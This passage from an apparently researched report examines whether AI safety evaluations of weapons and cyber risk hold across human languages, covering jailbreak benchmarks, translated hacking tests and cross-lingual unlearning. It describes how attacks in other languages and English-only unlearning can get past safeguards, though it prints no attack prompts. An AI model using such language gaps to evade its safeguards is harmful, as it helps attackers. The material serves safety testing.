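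These totals do not show how many questions concern CBRN. In a set the size of MultiJail, the number must be small. Even if a tenth of its requests concerned such weapons, there would be about 30 per language, and a model that answered three more of them in Swahili than in English would appear ten percentage points less safe in Swahili. To count the CBRN questions in any of these sets, someone would have to read and label the items, which a researcher with access to the data could do in a few days.

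Government institutes jointly ran the ten-language exercise mentioned earlier, which included Japanese and Korean. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists the subjects of its safeguard questions as privacy, crime, intellectual property and robustness to jailbreaks. CBRN is not among them, although some of these institutes work on such risks. Leaving it out makes sense for an exercise meant to compare methods, since translators and graders in many countries had to handle the questions. But because it was left out, the exercise's findings on language may not apply to weapons.

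#### Chinese

Chinese has the most material after English. *JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares six earlier sets used to test safety in Chinese, which range from about 900 to 100,000 items. SafetyBench, for example, has 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, but its seven categories are too broad to isolate CBRN.

Liu and colleagues, at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, created JailBench's 10,800 prompts by combining each of 540 harmful questions with 20 jailbreaks. They based their categories on a Chinese standard for the security of generative AI services. The categories cover 40 types of risk in five domains: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial offences, infringement of legal rights and "specific security needs".

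None of JailBench's five domains is about weapons, so any CBRN questions would have to fall under one of its 40 narrower types. If the questions were spread evenly and one type were devoted to CBRN, JailBench would have 13 or 14 distinct CBRN questions, varied to make about 270 prompts. That would be enough prompts to study the jailbreaks, but so few questions would cover little of chemistry, biology and nuclear physics.

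JailBench's categories are Chinese, but its questions are partly translated and partly synthetic. Liu and colleagues collected many of the questions from public datasets, translated them into Chinese and corrected them by hand. Where a category had too few, they had ChatGPT write more.

On the plain questions, the 13 tested models gave harmful answers in 3.2% of cases on average, with a rate of 0.9% for models from Chinese developers and 4.6% for foreign ones. The Chinese models did especially well on core socialist values, which suggests that their developers trained them hardest on what the Chinese authorities care about most. A good overall score in Chinese may therefore reflect caution about politics more than caution about weapons.

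Chinese institutions may test models in English. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, publish evaluations of frontier risks that include biology and chemistry, but these draw on English benchmarks such as WMDP. Their results should count as evidence about performance in Chinese only where the documentation names Chinese as the test language.

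#### Japanese and Korean

AnswerCarefully is a set of 1,800 Japanese questions with reference answers. The questions were written by hand to fit life in Japan, which makes the set one of the better examples of native-authored items. Its risk categories come from earlier English sets designed for general safety, so a question about a chemical weapon would probably fall under a wider heading, such as help with illegal activities. The set can test whether a model responds acceptably to risky questions in natural Japanese, but it was not built to measure expertise in weapons.

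The international exercise provides safeguard results in Korean for other harms. Korea's AI Safety Institute and Seoul National University are partners in the MLCommons image project. If their contribution covers all twelve hazards, it could provide a documented set of CBRNE prompts in Korean.

### Translations of the English capability tests

All the test sets described after the Apertus tests measure safeguards. Translating the benchmarks that developers already use could provide evidence on capability in other languages, but neither WMDP nor the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has a known official translation.

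VCT would be harder to translate than WMDP because its makers do not release the questions openly, so a translator would need their permission. Many questions also depend on images, and any labels in the images would need translating. But a translated VCT would test practical troubleshooting, which is closer to what an attacker would need help with than the facts in a multiple-choice quiz.

### Coverage by type of weapon

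The table compares the two projects that name CBRNE as a subject. The last column lists the English capability tests, from the well-known benchmarks described earlier, that could be translated.

| Weapon type | Apertus manual tests (capability and safeguards) | AILuminate in French and Chinese (safeguards) | English capability tests available to translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Within the threat model, no scores | In the category, number of prompts unknown | WMDP |
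| Biological | Excluded | In the category, number of prompts unknown | WMDP, VCT, LAB-Bench, BioLP-Bench |
| Radiological | Within the threat model, no scores | In the category, number of prompts unknown | None of the main ones |
| Nuclear | Excluded | In the category, number of prompts unknown | None of the main ones |
| High-yield explosives | Within the threat model, no scores | In the category, number of prompts unknown | None of the main ones |

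Nuclear weapons are the least covered area. The only documented test material in another language is an unknown share of AILuminate's prompts, which test whether a chatbot withholds dangerous information rather than how much it knows. This may be partly because governments classify much of the relevant knowledge, so serious tests would be kept private. The gap is less alarming than it looks because nuclear material is hard to obtain.

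The same excuse is weaker for radiological weapons, which do not require a nuclear explosion. The Apertus threat model includes them, but Xu and colleagues published no separate result for them, and none of the main public benchmarks covers them, even in English. Yet Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain.

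## Which cyber tests exist in other languages?

The biggest cyber test outside English is SecBench, a quiz with about 39,000 questions in Chinese. Tests in which a model must break into a system, rather than answer questions about security, are much rarer. In early 2025 an international group of government institutes ran one such test, Cybench, in Japanese and Korean, but the group's write-up doesn't include success rates by language. The tests that now inform decisions about the most capable models have no publicly known versions in other languages.

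### Knowledge quizzes

*SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) comes from the Chinese internet company Tencent and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The team took 10,551 multiple-choice questions from sources such as exams and books, and collected another 34,272, along with 3,087 short-answer questions, through a public question-writing contest. Experienced security specialists rated the entries, and the team then removed duplicates and incomplete questions. Because the contest took place in a Chinese setting, 80.4% of the multiple-choice questions and 97.4% of the short-answer questions are in Chinese.

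The team left every question in its original language to preserve the meaning. SecBench is therefore one of the few large cyber tests in which most questions were originally written in the language they are asked in, without the odd phrasing that translation can introduce. But the Chinese and English parts contain different questions, so a gap between a model's two scores could come from the language or from the questions. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the 16 models that Jing and colleagues tested.

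| Model | Multiple choice, Chinese | Multiple choice, English | Short answer, Chinese | Short answer, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Turbo (Tencent) | 96 | 89 | 82 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 86 | 84 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 83 | 85 | 93 |
| Llama-3-70B | 91 | 80 | 69 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81 | 65 | 62 | 73 |

All 16 models scored 5 to 22 points higher in Chinese on the multiple-choice questions, but 14 of them did better in English on the short-answer questions. Language alone can hardly explain both results. Meta trained Llama-3-8B mostly on English text, yet it scored 15 points higher on the Chinese multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the English ones are harder.

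The English short-answer scores are also unreliable because they are based on only about 80 questions. Llama-3-70B scored 21 on these, while a much smaller model from the same family scored 73. A technical fault is a more likely explanation for the low score than a lack of knowledge. Isolating the effect of language would require giving models the same questions in both languages, and Jing and colleagues leave translating the questions to future work.

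SecBench scores are weak evidence of a model's ability to carry out attacks. One sample question describes an organisation that shuts down a file-transfer service after an assessment finds serious vulnerabilities in it. The model has to choose whether this counts as reducing, avoiding, transferring or accepting the risk. A security manager should know the answer, but it wouldn't help anyone break into a server. The nine subject areas include security management, regulations and cloud security, and about 91% of the multiple-choice questions test recall rather than reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older and weaker model than GPT-4o, came within five points of it on the multiple-choice part.

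A high score in Chinese shows that a model knows basic security concepts and the Chinese terms for them. Without this knowledge, it would struggle to follow technical instructions in Chinese. As with WMDP, a high score doesn't establish that the model can use that knowledge. The short-answer questions are more demanding, since 63% of them require reasoning. However, GPT-4o mini graded all the answers, including its own, and the team checked only a small sample of the grades by hand.

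CS-Eval, another public benchmark in Chinese and English, covers 42 categories of cybersecurity and sorts its questions into knowledge, ability and application. Even the application level is a written test, so CS-Eval has the same basic limitation as SecBench.

There is less material in Japanese. *日本語セキュリティLLMにおける継続事前学習と事後学習* (小島, 2026), a presentation from the research arm of the telecoms company KDDI, notes a shortage of good Japanese cybersecurity datasets and benchmarks. 小島 worked on a small Japanese model for security staff that companies could run on their own machines, because incident reports and internal logs are too sensitive to send to an outside provider. To measure progress, 小島 used a Japanese translation of CTIBench, an English benchmark on threat intelligence (finding out who is attacking and how).

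This defensive purpose helps explain why most of the tests are quizzes. A company that wants an assistant for its security team needs to know whether the model understands security in the team's language, but has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model can break into computer systems. Similar quizzes may well exist in Korean, Russian or Arabic, and an English-language search could easily miss them.

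### Cybench in Japanese and Korean

Cybench has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. In each, the agent has to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. Sixteen tasks involve cryptography, eight involve web security, and six require working out what a compiled program does. The other ten cover forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous puzzles.

In its second joint exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested whether prompting a model in another language changes its cyber capability. The UK led this part, which was separate from the ten-language test of safeguards. The Network ran Mistral Large, an open-weight French model, on Cybench and on an internal benchmark from France. Japan and South Korea supplied the translations.

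The UK gave the agent ten attempts at each task, with at most 100 messages per attempt, and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1. The 40 Cybench tasks, each attempted ten times in English and ten times in Korean, produced 800 samples. The French benchmark's 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts each, produced another 130,000. France has not published its benchmark, but the prompts were probably questions rather than hands-on tasks, because the Network counts them separately from the "agentic" tasks.

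The count of 800 leaves out Japanese. The Network's write-up mentions a separate Japanese analysis that compared Cybench runs in Japanese and English, but doesn't give its size. *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングとAISI国際ネットワーク* (瀬光, 2025), a slide deck from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists English, Japanese and Korean for the cyber track. It also lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large. The Network's write-up names only Mistral Large as a cyber model, so the Japanese team may have run the other two itself.

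The write-up gives no success rate for Mistral Large in any language, and its cyber findings are about method. The institutes agreed on prompts and software before they started, which saved time later and made the runs easier to compare than those of their first exercise, in November 2024. They warn against treating the results as evidence that any system is safe or unsafe to release. According to its abstract, the Japanese conference paper *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (築地, 柏田 and colleagues, 2025) outlines the results of the exercise, but the paper is password-protected on the conference site.

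Even with the scores, a test of 40 tasks could reveal only a large effect. If Mistral Large had solved 10% of its 400 English attempts, a gap of about four percentage points between English and Korean could be due to chance, even if all the attempts were independent. They were not, since a model that fails a puzzle once is likely to fail it again, so an even larger gap could be due to chance. Yet a drop from 10% to 6% would mean that the model had lost two-fifths of its successes. If the model could solve hardly any tasks in English, its score could not fall much in another language.

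### The third joint exercise

The Network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reported on a third exercise in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on cybersecurity and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Britain again led the cybersecurity strand, which did not vary the language.

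| | Second exercise, hands-on cyber part | Third exercise, cyber strand |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Cybench | Cybench and InterCode |
| Models | Mistral Large | Two unnamed open models |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 10 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.7, with variations from 0.55 to 1.15 |
| Limit per attempt | 100 messages | 2.5 million tokens, with a variation of 5 million |
| Other variations | Language of the prompts | Reasoning instructions and available tools |

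The institutes tested which settings change an agent's score. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, and Cybench was much harder than InterCode, a set of 79 tasks. A higher temperature lowered the score of one of the two models. Adding instructions on how to reason or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes.

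Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues note that the models could still solve the tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A translated test could have the same problem. If someone translated a file name in the instructions but not in the environment, the resulting failures would look like an effect of the language.

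The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, notes that earlier rounds showed small changes in method can have a large impact on results. This is a good reason to settle temperature and token limits before adding languages. It also means that the Network's most detailed cyber study did not answer the question raised by its previous one.

Singapore and its partners tested two agents on fraud and data leaks in English and eight other languages. On average, the agents behaved safely slightly more often in English, but the difference varied by model and type of task.

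There may have been no fourth exercise. AISI Japan's list of its international work, *活動(International)*, has entries up to May 2026 but none for another joint test. This is weak evidence, because the list covers only one member's news and the institutes could have run tests without announcing them.

### Cybench as a safeguard test

A Japanese project has since reused part of Cybench to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI (大塚, 2026, *JAI-Trust*). The team gathered 2,547 English items from Cybench, the cyber part of WMDP and two robustness sets, ART and Robustness Gym. They scored each item by its likely impact on a business and kept the top 20 from each set. A translation program produced a first Japanese version of these 80 items. Security specialists then revised it, leaving code, variables and similar elements in English so that the prompts would still work as attacks.

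The team then gave the items to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used a Google evaluation service to rate the answers as safe or unsafe. The model gave 75 safe answers in English and 73 in Japanese. WMDP and Cybench each had one fewer safe answer in Japanese, a difference of five percentage points per set. The other two sets had the same number of safe answers in both languages.

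大塚 interprets this as a sign that the model is more vulnerable in Japanese. Two answers out of 80 are too few to support that, because a second run could erase or reverse the difference. The test measures safeguards, even though half its items come from capability benchmarks. The original Cybench checks whether an agent captures the flag, but this test checks only whether the model's reply to the same task contains something harmful.

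The project's plans are more relevant to capability. The slides describe evaluating models' cyber capability as urgent and announce a full set of cybersecurity and agent tests in Japanese. The group also plans to build an agent in 2026 that searches other AI systems for weaknesses. Japan's AI Safety Institute has also done some hands-on testing. For *AIが見つける脆弱性に違い!*, it had three models look for vulnerabilities in the same software, although it was comparing the models rather than languages.

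### The tests behind current decisions

Cybench is the only hands-on cyber benchmark with documented translations, but the JAI-Trust slides describe its scores as saturated, meaning that the top models solve so much of it that it hardly separates them. Developers and governments can therefore no longer rely on it to judge new models.

Evaluators now use harder tests. UK AISI assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its own capture-the-flag tasks and on cyber ranges. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. None of these tests, nor any of the developers' private tasks, has a publicly known version in a language other than English. Kimi K3 would be an obvious model to test in both English and Chinese, since the comparison could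 show whether English prompts understate what a Chinese model can do.

CyberGym is public, so outsiders could translate it. According to *CyberGymリーダーボードで首位*, by the security company Trend Micro, it covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities. An agent succeeds if it produces an input that triggers the flaw in the vulnerable version of a program but not in the corrected one. Trend Micro reported a score of 97% for its own system, more than 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. The system used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, as its main model, and Trend Micro credits the software around the model for the result. Participants grade their own entries, so the score calls for some caution. But if the surrounding software can change a score by that much, a comparison between languages has to use the same software for each one.

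Hands-on cyber tests are easier to score than most multilingual tests because a program can check whether a flag is correct or an exploit works, whatever the language. Testers therefore don't need fluent graders or an LLM judge, both of which caused trouble in the Network's multilingual work. They would still need a specialist to check that each translated task was neither vaguer nor easier than the original. Checking 40 short task descriptions is a small job compared with building the benchmark.

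### When "multilingual" means programming languages

Many coding benchmarks have "multilingual" in their names, but the word usually refers to programming languages, so the names can make testing across human languages seem more common than it is. SWE-bench Multilingual, for instance, tests whether models can repair software in nine programming languages, including Java, Rust and PHP. A high score shows that a model isn't limited to Python, but not how well it would do if a user described the problem in Korean.

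HumanEval-XL pairs 23 human languages with 12 programming languages, so it can show whether a model writes worse code when the request is in another human language. But its tasks are short programming exercises, which are very different from finding a vulnerability in a large program or moving through a network. A "multilingual" coding result is evidence about human languages only if the testers varied the human language, not just the programming language.

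### Is cyber work in English anyway?

Translated cyber tests might add little, because an agent that receives its instructions in Korean would still do most of its work in English. Programming languages use English keywords, most security tools print English output, and much of the documentation is in English.

In the third joint exercise, one model solved more than half of the InterCode tasks within 125,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 300-token task description would make up only about 0.2% of that. Agents also tend to return to English on their own. In the fraud and data-leak strand, one of the models replied in Telugu to Telugu tasks only about half the time. This is inconvenient for a Telugu speaker, but switching to English could help a model with a hacking task because it knows English best.

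The best evidence against the argument comes from the same strand. The Canadian team that prepared the Farsi version left the tools' names, parameters and documentation in English because Farsi-speaking programmers normally do the same. It translated the requests and much of the tools' input and output. The agents still failed to operate the tools much more often in Farsi than in English. When they went along with a harmful request, they often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi rather than safer.

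This suggests that a few pieces of foreign-language text can disrupt an agent even when the code around them is in English. It doesn't show that the same would happen in hacking, because the tasks involved things like sending messages and transferring money, and inconsistent translations caused some of the tool failures. The Canadian team expects the gap to change as models improve in Farsi. A stronger model might translate the request correctly at the start and then work as well as it would in English.

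A translated Cybench also tests only part of what language could affect, because the instructions change but the system under attack remains in English. A company in Osaka may have Japanese file names, internal manuals and employee messages, which an intruder would have to understand to find anything valuable. The Frontier Model Forum suggests including material such as network diagrams in the target language. Many real attacks also begin with a deceptive message to an employee. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly leave out this step, where language matters far more than in a cryptography puzzle.

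Some technical knowledge is written in languages other than English. China, for example, runs national vulnerability databases in Chinese. No public cyber test has measured whether prompting a model in Chinese brings out knowledge that prompting it in English does not.

The argument is weakest for uplift. Like the Serbian reader in the Apertus example, someone who reads no English has less material to work with, so a model's explanations may help them more. Translation programs reduce this difference but don't remove it, because a literal translation of a manual is harder to use than a thorough explanation. The dominance of English is a reason both to expect similar scores across languages from an agent that works alone and to test how much the model helps people who don't read English.

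The argument also doesn't apply to safeguards, because whether a model refuses depends largely on the request, which is the part that isn't in English.

Changing the language of the instructions probably makes little difference when a strong model attacks an English-language system. This is still a guess, but the Network already has data that could test it for one older model, Mistral Large. It could start by publishing how many of the model's 400 attempts in English and 400 in Korean succeeded.

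## Does a model's dangerous ability change with the language?

On ordinary tasks, language models usually do better in English than in other languages. In a large test from August 2026, the best agents lost about 9 or 10 percentage points on average when the language changed from English. Direct evidence on dangerous abilities is scarce, since neither the translated Cybench runs nor the Apertus tests came with scores by language. The evidence comes mostly from office tasks, school science and invented facts. It suggests that English is normally the right language to test first. But an English score can miss some of a model's knowledge and understate how much the model helps people who don't read English.

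### The argument for testing only in English

A developer with little time could argue for testing only in English. Models do best in English, the argument goes, because they are trained on more text in English than in any other language. Anyone able to carry out a serious attack can translate a request into English and the answer back, or have a program do it. The English score would therefore be an upper limit on what anyone could get from the model in another language, such as Hausa. Testing in more languages would cost money and expose sensitive questions to more translators, without ever raising the estimate of the danger.

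A model that scores higher on average in English may still solve some tasks only in another language. For example, it might solve 80 of 100 puzzles in English and 70 in Japanese. If five of those 70 are puzzles it failed in English, someone who tries both languages can solve 85. An attacker needs only one language that works, so English performance has to be a ceiling for each dangerous task, and an average can't establish that.

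### How much agents lose outside English

The best recent evidence on whether models do best in English comes from Meta. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated an English benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. In one task, the agent has to save a set of apartments, work out their average price and email a broker. The 640 tasks are split equally between carrying out instructions, finding information, adapting to changes and dealing with ambiguous requests.

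A translation model put the requests, app contents and expected answers into ten languages. A program then compared each agent's actions with the expected ones, and an LLM judge graded free text such as emails. The team checked the judge against human verdicts in every language. Agreement ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

The main measure is pass@3, the percentage of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The table shows pass@3 for three of the seven agents, averaged over the four kinds of task. Kimi 2.6 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

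| Language | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 68 | 66 |
| Spanish | 79 | 60 | 58 |
| Indonesian | 76 | 61 | 53 |
| Portuguese | 75 | 61 | 55 |
| Turkish | 75 | 60 | 54 |
| French | 74 | 60 | 56 |
| Hindi | 73 | 56 | 52 |
| German | 71 | 61 | 54 |
| Italian | 71 | 61 | 56 |
| Chinese | 71 | 54 | 53 |
| Japanese | 69 | 51 | 52 |

All three score highest in English, even Kimi, whose developer is Chinese. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.1 points lower outside English, GPT-5.4 9.9 points lower and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 8.8 points lower. The four open-weight models scored between 11.9 and 18.4 points lower. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, whose gaps may differ.

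The evidence is mixed on whether the gap disappears as models improve. Caciolai and colleagues also tested four Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, counting single attempts. The gap between English and other languages grew from 8.1 points for the weakest model to 12.7 for the strongest, but it shrank as a share of the English score, from about 45% to about 40%.

Part of the gap also comes from the test. For Claude, Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to real mistakes by the model, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to faulty grading. One task mentioned events "whose titles begin with" a certain word, and several translations turned "titles" into job titles, so the agent searched for the wrong thing. The 55% is probably too high, because the test fails an agent that makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result in more steps than expected. Claude's gap on single attempts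 was 14.0 points, so about 8 points would come from the model's mistakes if the 55% were correct.

The smaller loss with three attempts (9.1 points, compared with 14.0 with one) shows that Claude could often still do the task in another language, but less reliably. Someone who can check the result and try again would lose less than someone who gets a single chance, such as an intruder whose first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

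Most of the mistakes were about what the user wanted. The agents took the wrong number of actions or wrote poor replies more often than in English, while errors in figures and categories hardly increased. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" but has two such contacts. In English, Claude asked which one to delete. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, which don't have to mark whether a noun is singular, it deleted both. If the same pattern holds for technical questions, a clearly worded request might work almost as well in other languages as in English.

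### Tasks with more prose lose more

An earlier benchmark, *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of which tasks depend on the language. It translated four English benchmarks into eleven languages. Each agent kept the same model, tools and instructions, and only the language of the request changed. The websites, files and code it worked with stayed in English, whereas OmnilingualGAIA2 also translates the contents of the apps.

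One of the four benchmarks measures whether an agent resists attacks. The other three measure capability, and the table shows the scores with GPT-5 mini as the model for every agent. The averages are calculated from the scores for each language.

| Benchmark | Task | English | Average of the other 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions for a general assistant | 55.3% | 46.2% |
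| MATH | Hard school mathematics | 82% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench | Software faults | 32% | 31.7% |

Scores also fell the most on GAIA in the main experiment, where each agent ran on a different model. OpenAI's o1 scored 47.4% in English and averaged 35.8% in the other languages. Hofman and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of a task's text changes with the language. A GAIA question is almost entirely prose, but much of a mathematics problem is formulas and much of a software task is code. This explanation fits the results, though four benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule.

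The average can also stay stable when a model does badly in one language. The older GPT-4 solved 51% of the mathematics problems in English and about 42% in Korean.

This somewhat supports the guess that language matters more for biology and chemistry questions than for hacking tasks, though neither project tested hazardous material.

### Science questions and comprehension

An agent can fail for many reasons, so question sets give a cleaner measure of what a model knows. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates a dozen English benchmarks into 61 languages. It leaves out any question that failed the quality checks in even one language, so every language has the same questions. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 94.7% in English on the harder of two sets of school science questions, and its average across languages was 7 points lower. On the easier set, it scored 98.6% in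 English and averaged 93.6% across languages. On MMLU, the standard academic test, the drop was only about 2 points.

These scores are too old to show how large the gap is in current models, and frontier developers don't always publish newer ones. Caciolai and colleagues note that multilingual results for frontier agents mostly come from translated academic questions, and that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 has no multilingual results. School science is also much easier than the knowledge that worries weapons experts. A quick improvement would be to run current models on MuBench's 448 translated questions from GPQA, a set written for people with graduate training in science.

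There is also evidence against the assumption that models always perform best in English. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026), linguists asked three models short comprehension questions in twelve languages. In one item, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The linguists adapted the questions by hand and asked native speakers the same ones.

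None of the three models did best in English. GPT-4o answered 94% of questions correctly in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 82% in English. DeepSeek-V3 scored 93% in Italian and 75% in English, and Grok-3 scored 92% in Spanish and 91% in English. All three did worst in Japanese, scoring 51% to 59%, while Japanese speakers scored 98%.

The result doesn't overturn the findings on agents, where English led by a clear margin, because understanding a tricky sentence is very different from technical skill, and these models are from 2024 and early 2025. But Catalan has far less text online than English, so the amount of text can't be the only factor in how well a model reads a language. Moskvina and colleagues found that a language's closeness to Spanish predicted the scores better than its closeness to English.

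### Does translation remove the gap?

The argument for English also depends on an attacker being able to translate without losing much. Hofman and colleagues tested this by translating the foreign-language GAIA questions back into English before giving them to the agent. The average score rose from 35.8% to 42%, recovering about half of the loss. When the agent could choose whether to translate, it scored 40.9%.

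Translation is a more likely cause of the remaining gap than the weaker reasoning across languages that Hofman and colleagues suggest, because the agent in this test was reading English. Every question had been translated from English into another language and back, losing some detail each time. Native speakers who checked a quarter of the translations judged about 6% of them unanswerable. The answers were also translated before grading, which required a match with the reference answer.

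A real user would translate a request only once, from a language they know well, so the loss should be smaller than in the experiment. Even there, it was small for some languages. After translation, Portuguese questions scored 46.8%, practically the same as English, while Japanese questions scored 37.6%. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for a Portuguese speaker with a good translation program and less so for a Japanese speaker, although current programs are better than the ones in this test.

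### Knowledge that English questions can't reveal

OmnilingualGAIA2, MAPS and most of MuBench share a bias because they start with English-language questions about things that English speakers know. Such a test can show that a model fails to recall or understand something in Hindi, but not that it can give information in Hindi that it doesn't give in English. MuBench also excludes questions that don't suit every culture, which makes the languages easier to compare but removes much of the material where another language might have an advantage.

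The importance of technical literature with no English edition depends on how well a model carries facts from one language to another. Hofman and colleagues cite earlier research in which even large models such as GPT-4 could not always use knowledge across languages. If models sometimes fail to recall in Korean what they learned from English text, the reverse should sometimes happen too. But Lu and Koehn found that false information given to a model in one language could spread to its answers in others. Together, these findings suggest that models carry some of their knowledge between languages, but not all of it.

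For most hazardous topics, the language probably makes little difference to a model's ability, because so much of the world's scientific literature is in English. The difference would be largest on topics where a country had its own research tradition and published little of that research abroad. A model trained on a lot of text in that country's language would be the most likely to show it.

### Forgetting in one language

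Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or to remove it afterwards by unlearning. Either method could leave the model more capable in another language than in English. A model can still learn hazardous content from a Russian document if the filter recognises such content only in English. Similarly, unlearning with only English examples may lower the English score while the knowledge stays available in Russian. Some experiments have tested unlearning, but they don't test filters directly.

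Researchers usually run these experiments on invented facts because they can control exactly what the model knows. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, proceeded like this:

1. They invented 40 people, each with a name and seven attributes such as a birthday, a job and a hobby.
2. They turned these into 280 questions with answers, in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean.
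3. They trained two small models on all five versions until the models could recite the answers almost perfectly.
4. They chose some of the facts for removal and ran the unlearning with the English questions only.
5. They asked about the removed facts in all five languages, and about other facts to check for damage.

Normal training adjusts a model so that the correct answer becomes more likely. One of their unlearning methods, gradient ascent, reverses this for the facts to be removed. The other method, called gradient difference, also protects the rest by minimising this quantity:

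loss = α × (average log-probability of the answers to forget) − (average log-probability of the answers to keep)

The loss falls when the unwanted answers become less likely and the other answers become more likely. The number α sets how heavily forgetting counts, and it was 1 in the results below. These results show how often each model still gave exactly the right answer about a fact it was supposed to forget.

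| Language of the question | Llama 2 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36% | 0% |
| German | 57% | 0% |
| Russian | 64% | 0% |
| Korean | 64% | 0% |
| Chinese | 64% | 64% |

Unlearning had more effect on Llama 2 in English than in any other language. Even in English, it did not really remove the information, since the model's answers were still either identical to the originals or overlapped heavily with them. Anyone who tested the model only in English would have overestimated how well the unlearning had worked.

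After unlearning, Qwen2, a Chinese model with stronger multilingual skills, answered almost every question in Chinese, whatever language the question was in. The scoring compared each reply with an answer in the language of the question, so correct Chinese replies to questions in other languages counted as forgotten, and the model appeared to have forgotten everything except in Chinese. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend grading the meaning of an answer instead of its wording. The unlearning also damaged the model, which could no longer answer the English questions about facts it was meant to keep.

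The other study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), compared more methods, testing six unlearning methods on several families of open-weight models. Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and added versions of the Chinese and Hindi in the Latin alphabet. In most runs, they removed facts in one language and asked about them in another.

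Five of the six methods failed across languages. But most of these also failed when the unlearning and the test were both in English, so their failure is little evidence about the effect of language. Only UNLEARN met TOFU's statistical standard for forgetting across languages. It identifies and removes the part of the model's weights most involved in the unwanted facts. Lizzo and Heck developed this method themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

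Even UNLEARN worked less well for Chinese and Hindi in their own scripts. It worked better with the romanised versions, and better still when the unlearning covered several languages at once. Removing facts in English also affected other languages more than removing them in other languages affected English. This suggests that models store much of a fact in a form shared across languages and some of it in a form tied to one language or script. If so, unlearning in English would remove much of the knowledge, and the rest would be most likely to survive in languages with a different script.

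#### What this says about hazardous knowledge

Recall of an invented birthday is a poor proxy for expertise in virology, because a birthday is a single fact that a model either recites or doesn't. Dangerous expertise consists of many connected facts and the ability to apply them, so a model that lost some of those facts might be able to work them out from the others.

Hwang and colleagues also trained their models on every fact in five languages, so unlearning in one language was likely to leave some knowledge intact in the other four. A real model has probably learned most hazardous science from English text, so unlearning in English might remove more of it. The models Hwang and colleagues used were also small and two or more generations old. Lizzo and Heck found that newer models forgot more consistently across languages.

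These studies support the limited conclusion that a low English score after unlearning in English does not prove that the knowledge is gone. A translated version of WMDP could show how much this matters for knowledge close to what is actually dangerous. Its multiple-choice format would also avoid the problem that distorted Qwen2's scores, as long as the model still answers with a letter.

### People who can't work in English

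A model can be worse in a language and still provide more uplift there. In an invented example, two mechanics have to plan the repair of an unfamiliar tractor, and an expert marks their plans out of 100.

| | With a search engine | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic who reads English | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Mechanic who reads only Hindi | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The model helps produce a better plan in English than in Hindi, so the English result is an upper limit on the plan's quality. But the mechanic who reads only Hindi gains twice as much from the model as an English speaker does, because there was so little to find in Hindi without it. A trial with English speakers would measure an uplift of 20 and miss the larger gain.

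A translation program could help the second mechanic, but it would also make English websites readable and raise the 20, so the uplift might be larger or smaller than 40. This mechanic would also find it harder to notice a mistake in an English answer or to ask a precise follow-up question. Neither Caciolai and colleagues nor Hofman and colleagues measured any of this, because their agents worked alone.

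### When an English score is a ceiling

The argument for testing only in English is right under certain conditions. An English score is probably a ceiling if:

- it measures what the model can do, and not how much a person gains from it
- the relevant knowledge is well covered in English text
- the developer hasn't filtered or unlearned that knowledge only in English
- the tested model doesn't hold back in English, for example because it refuses more often there
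- the user can translate accurately, or the model works without a user.

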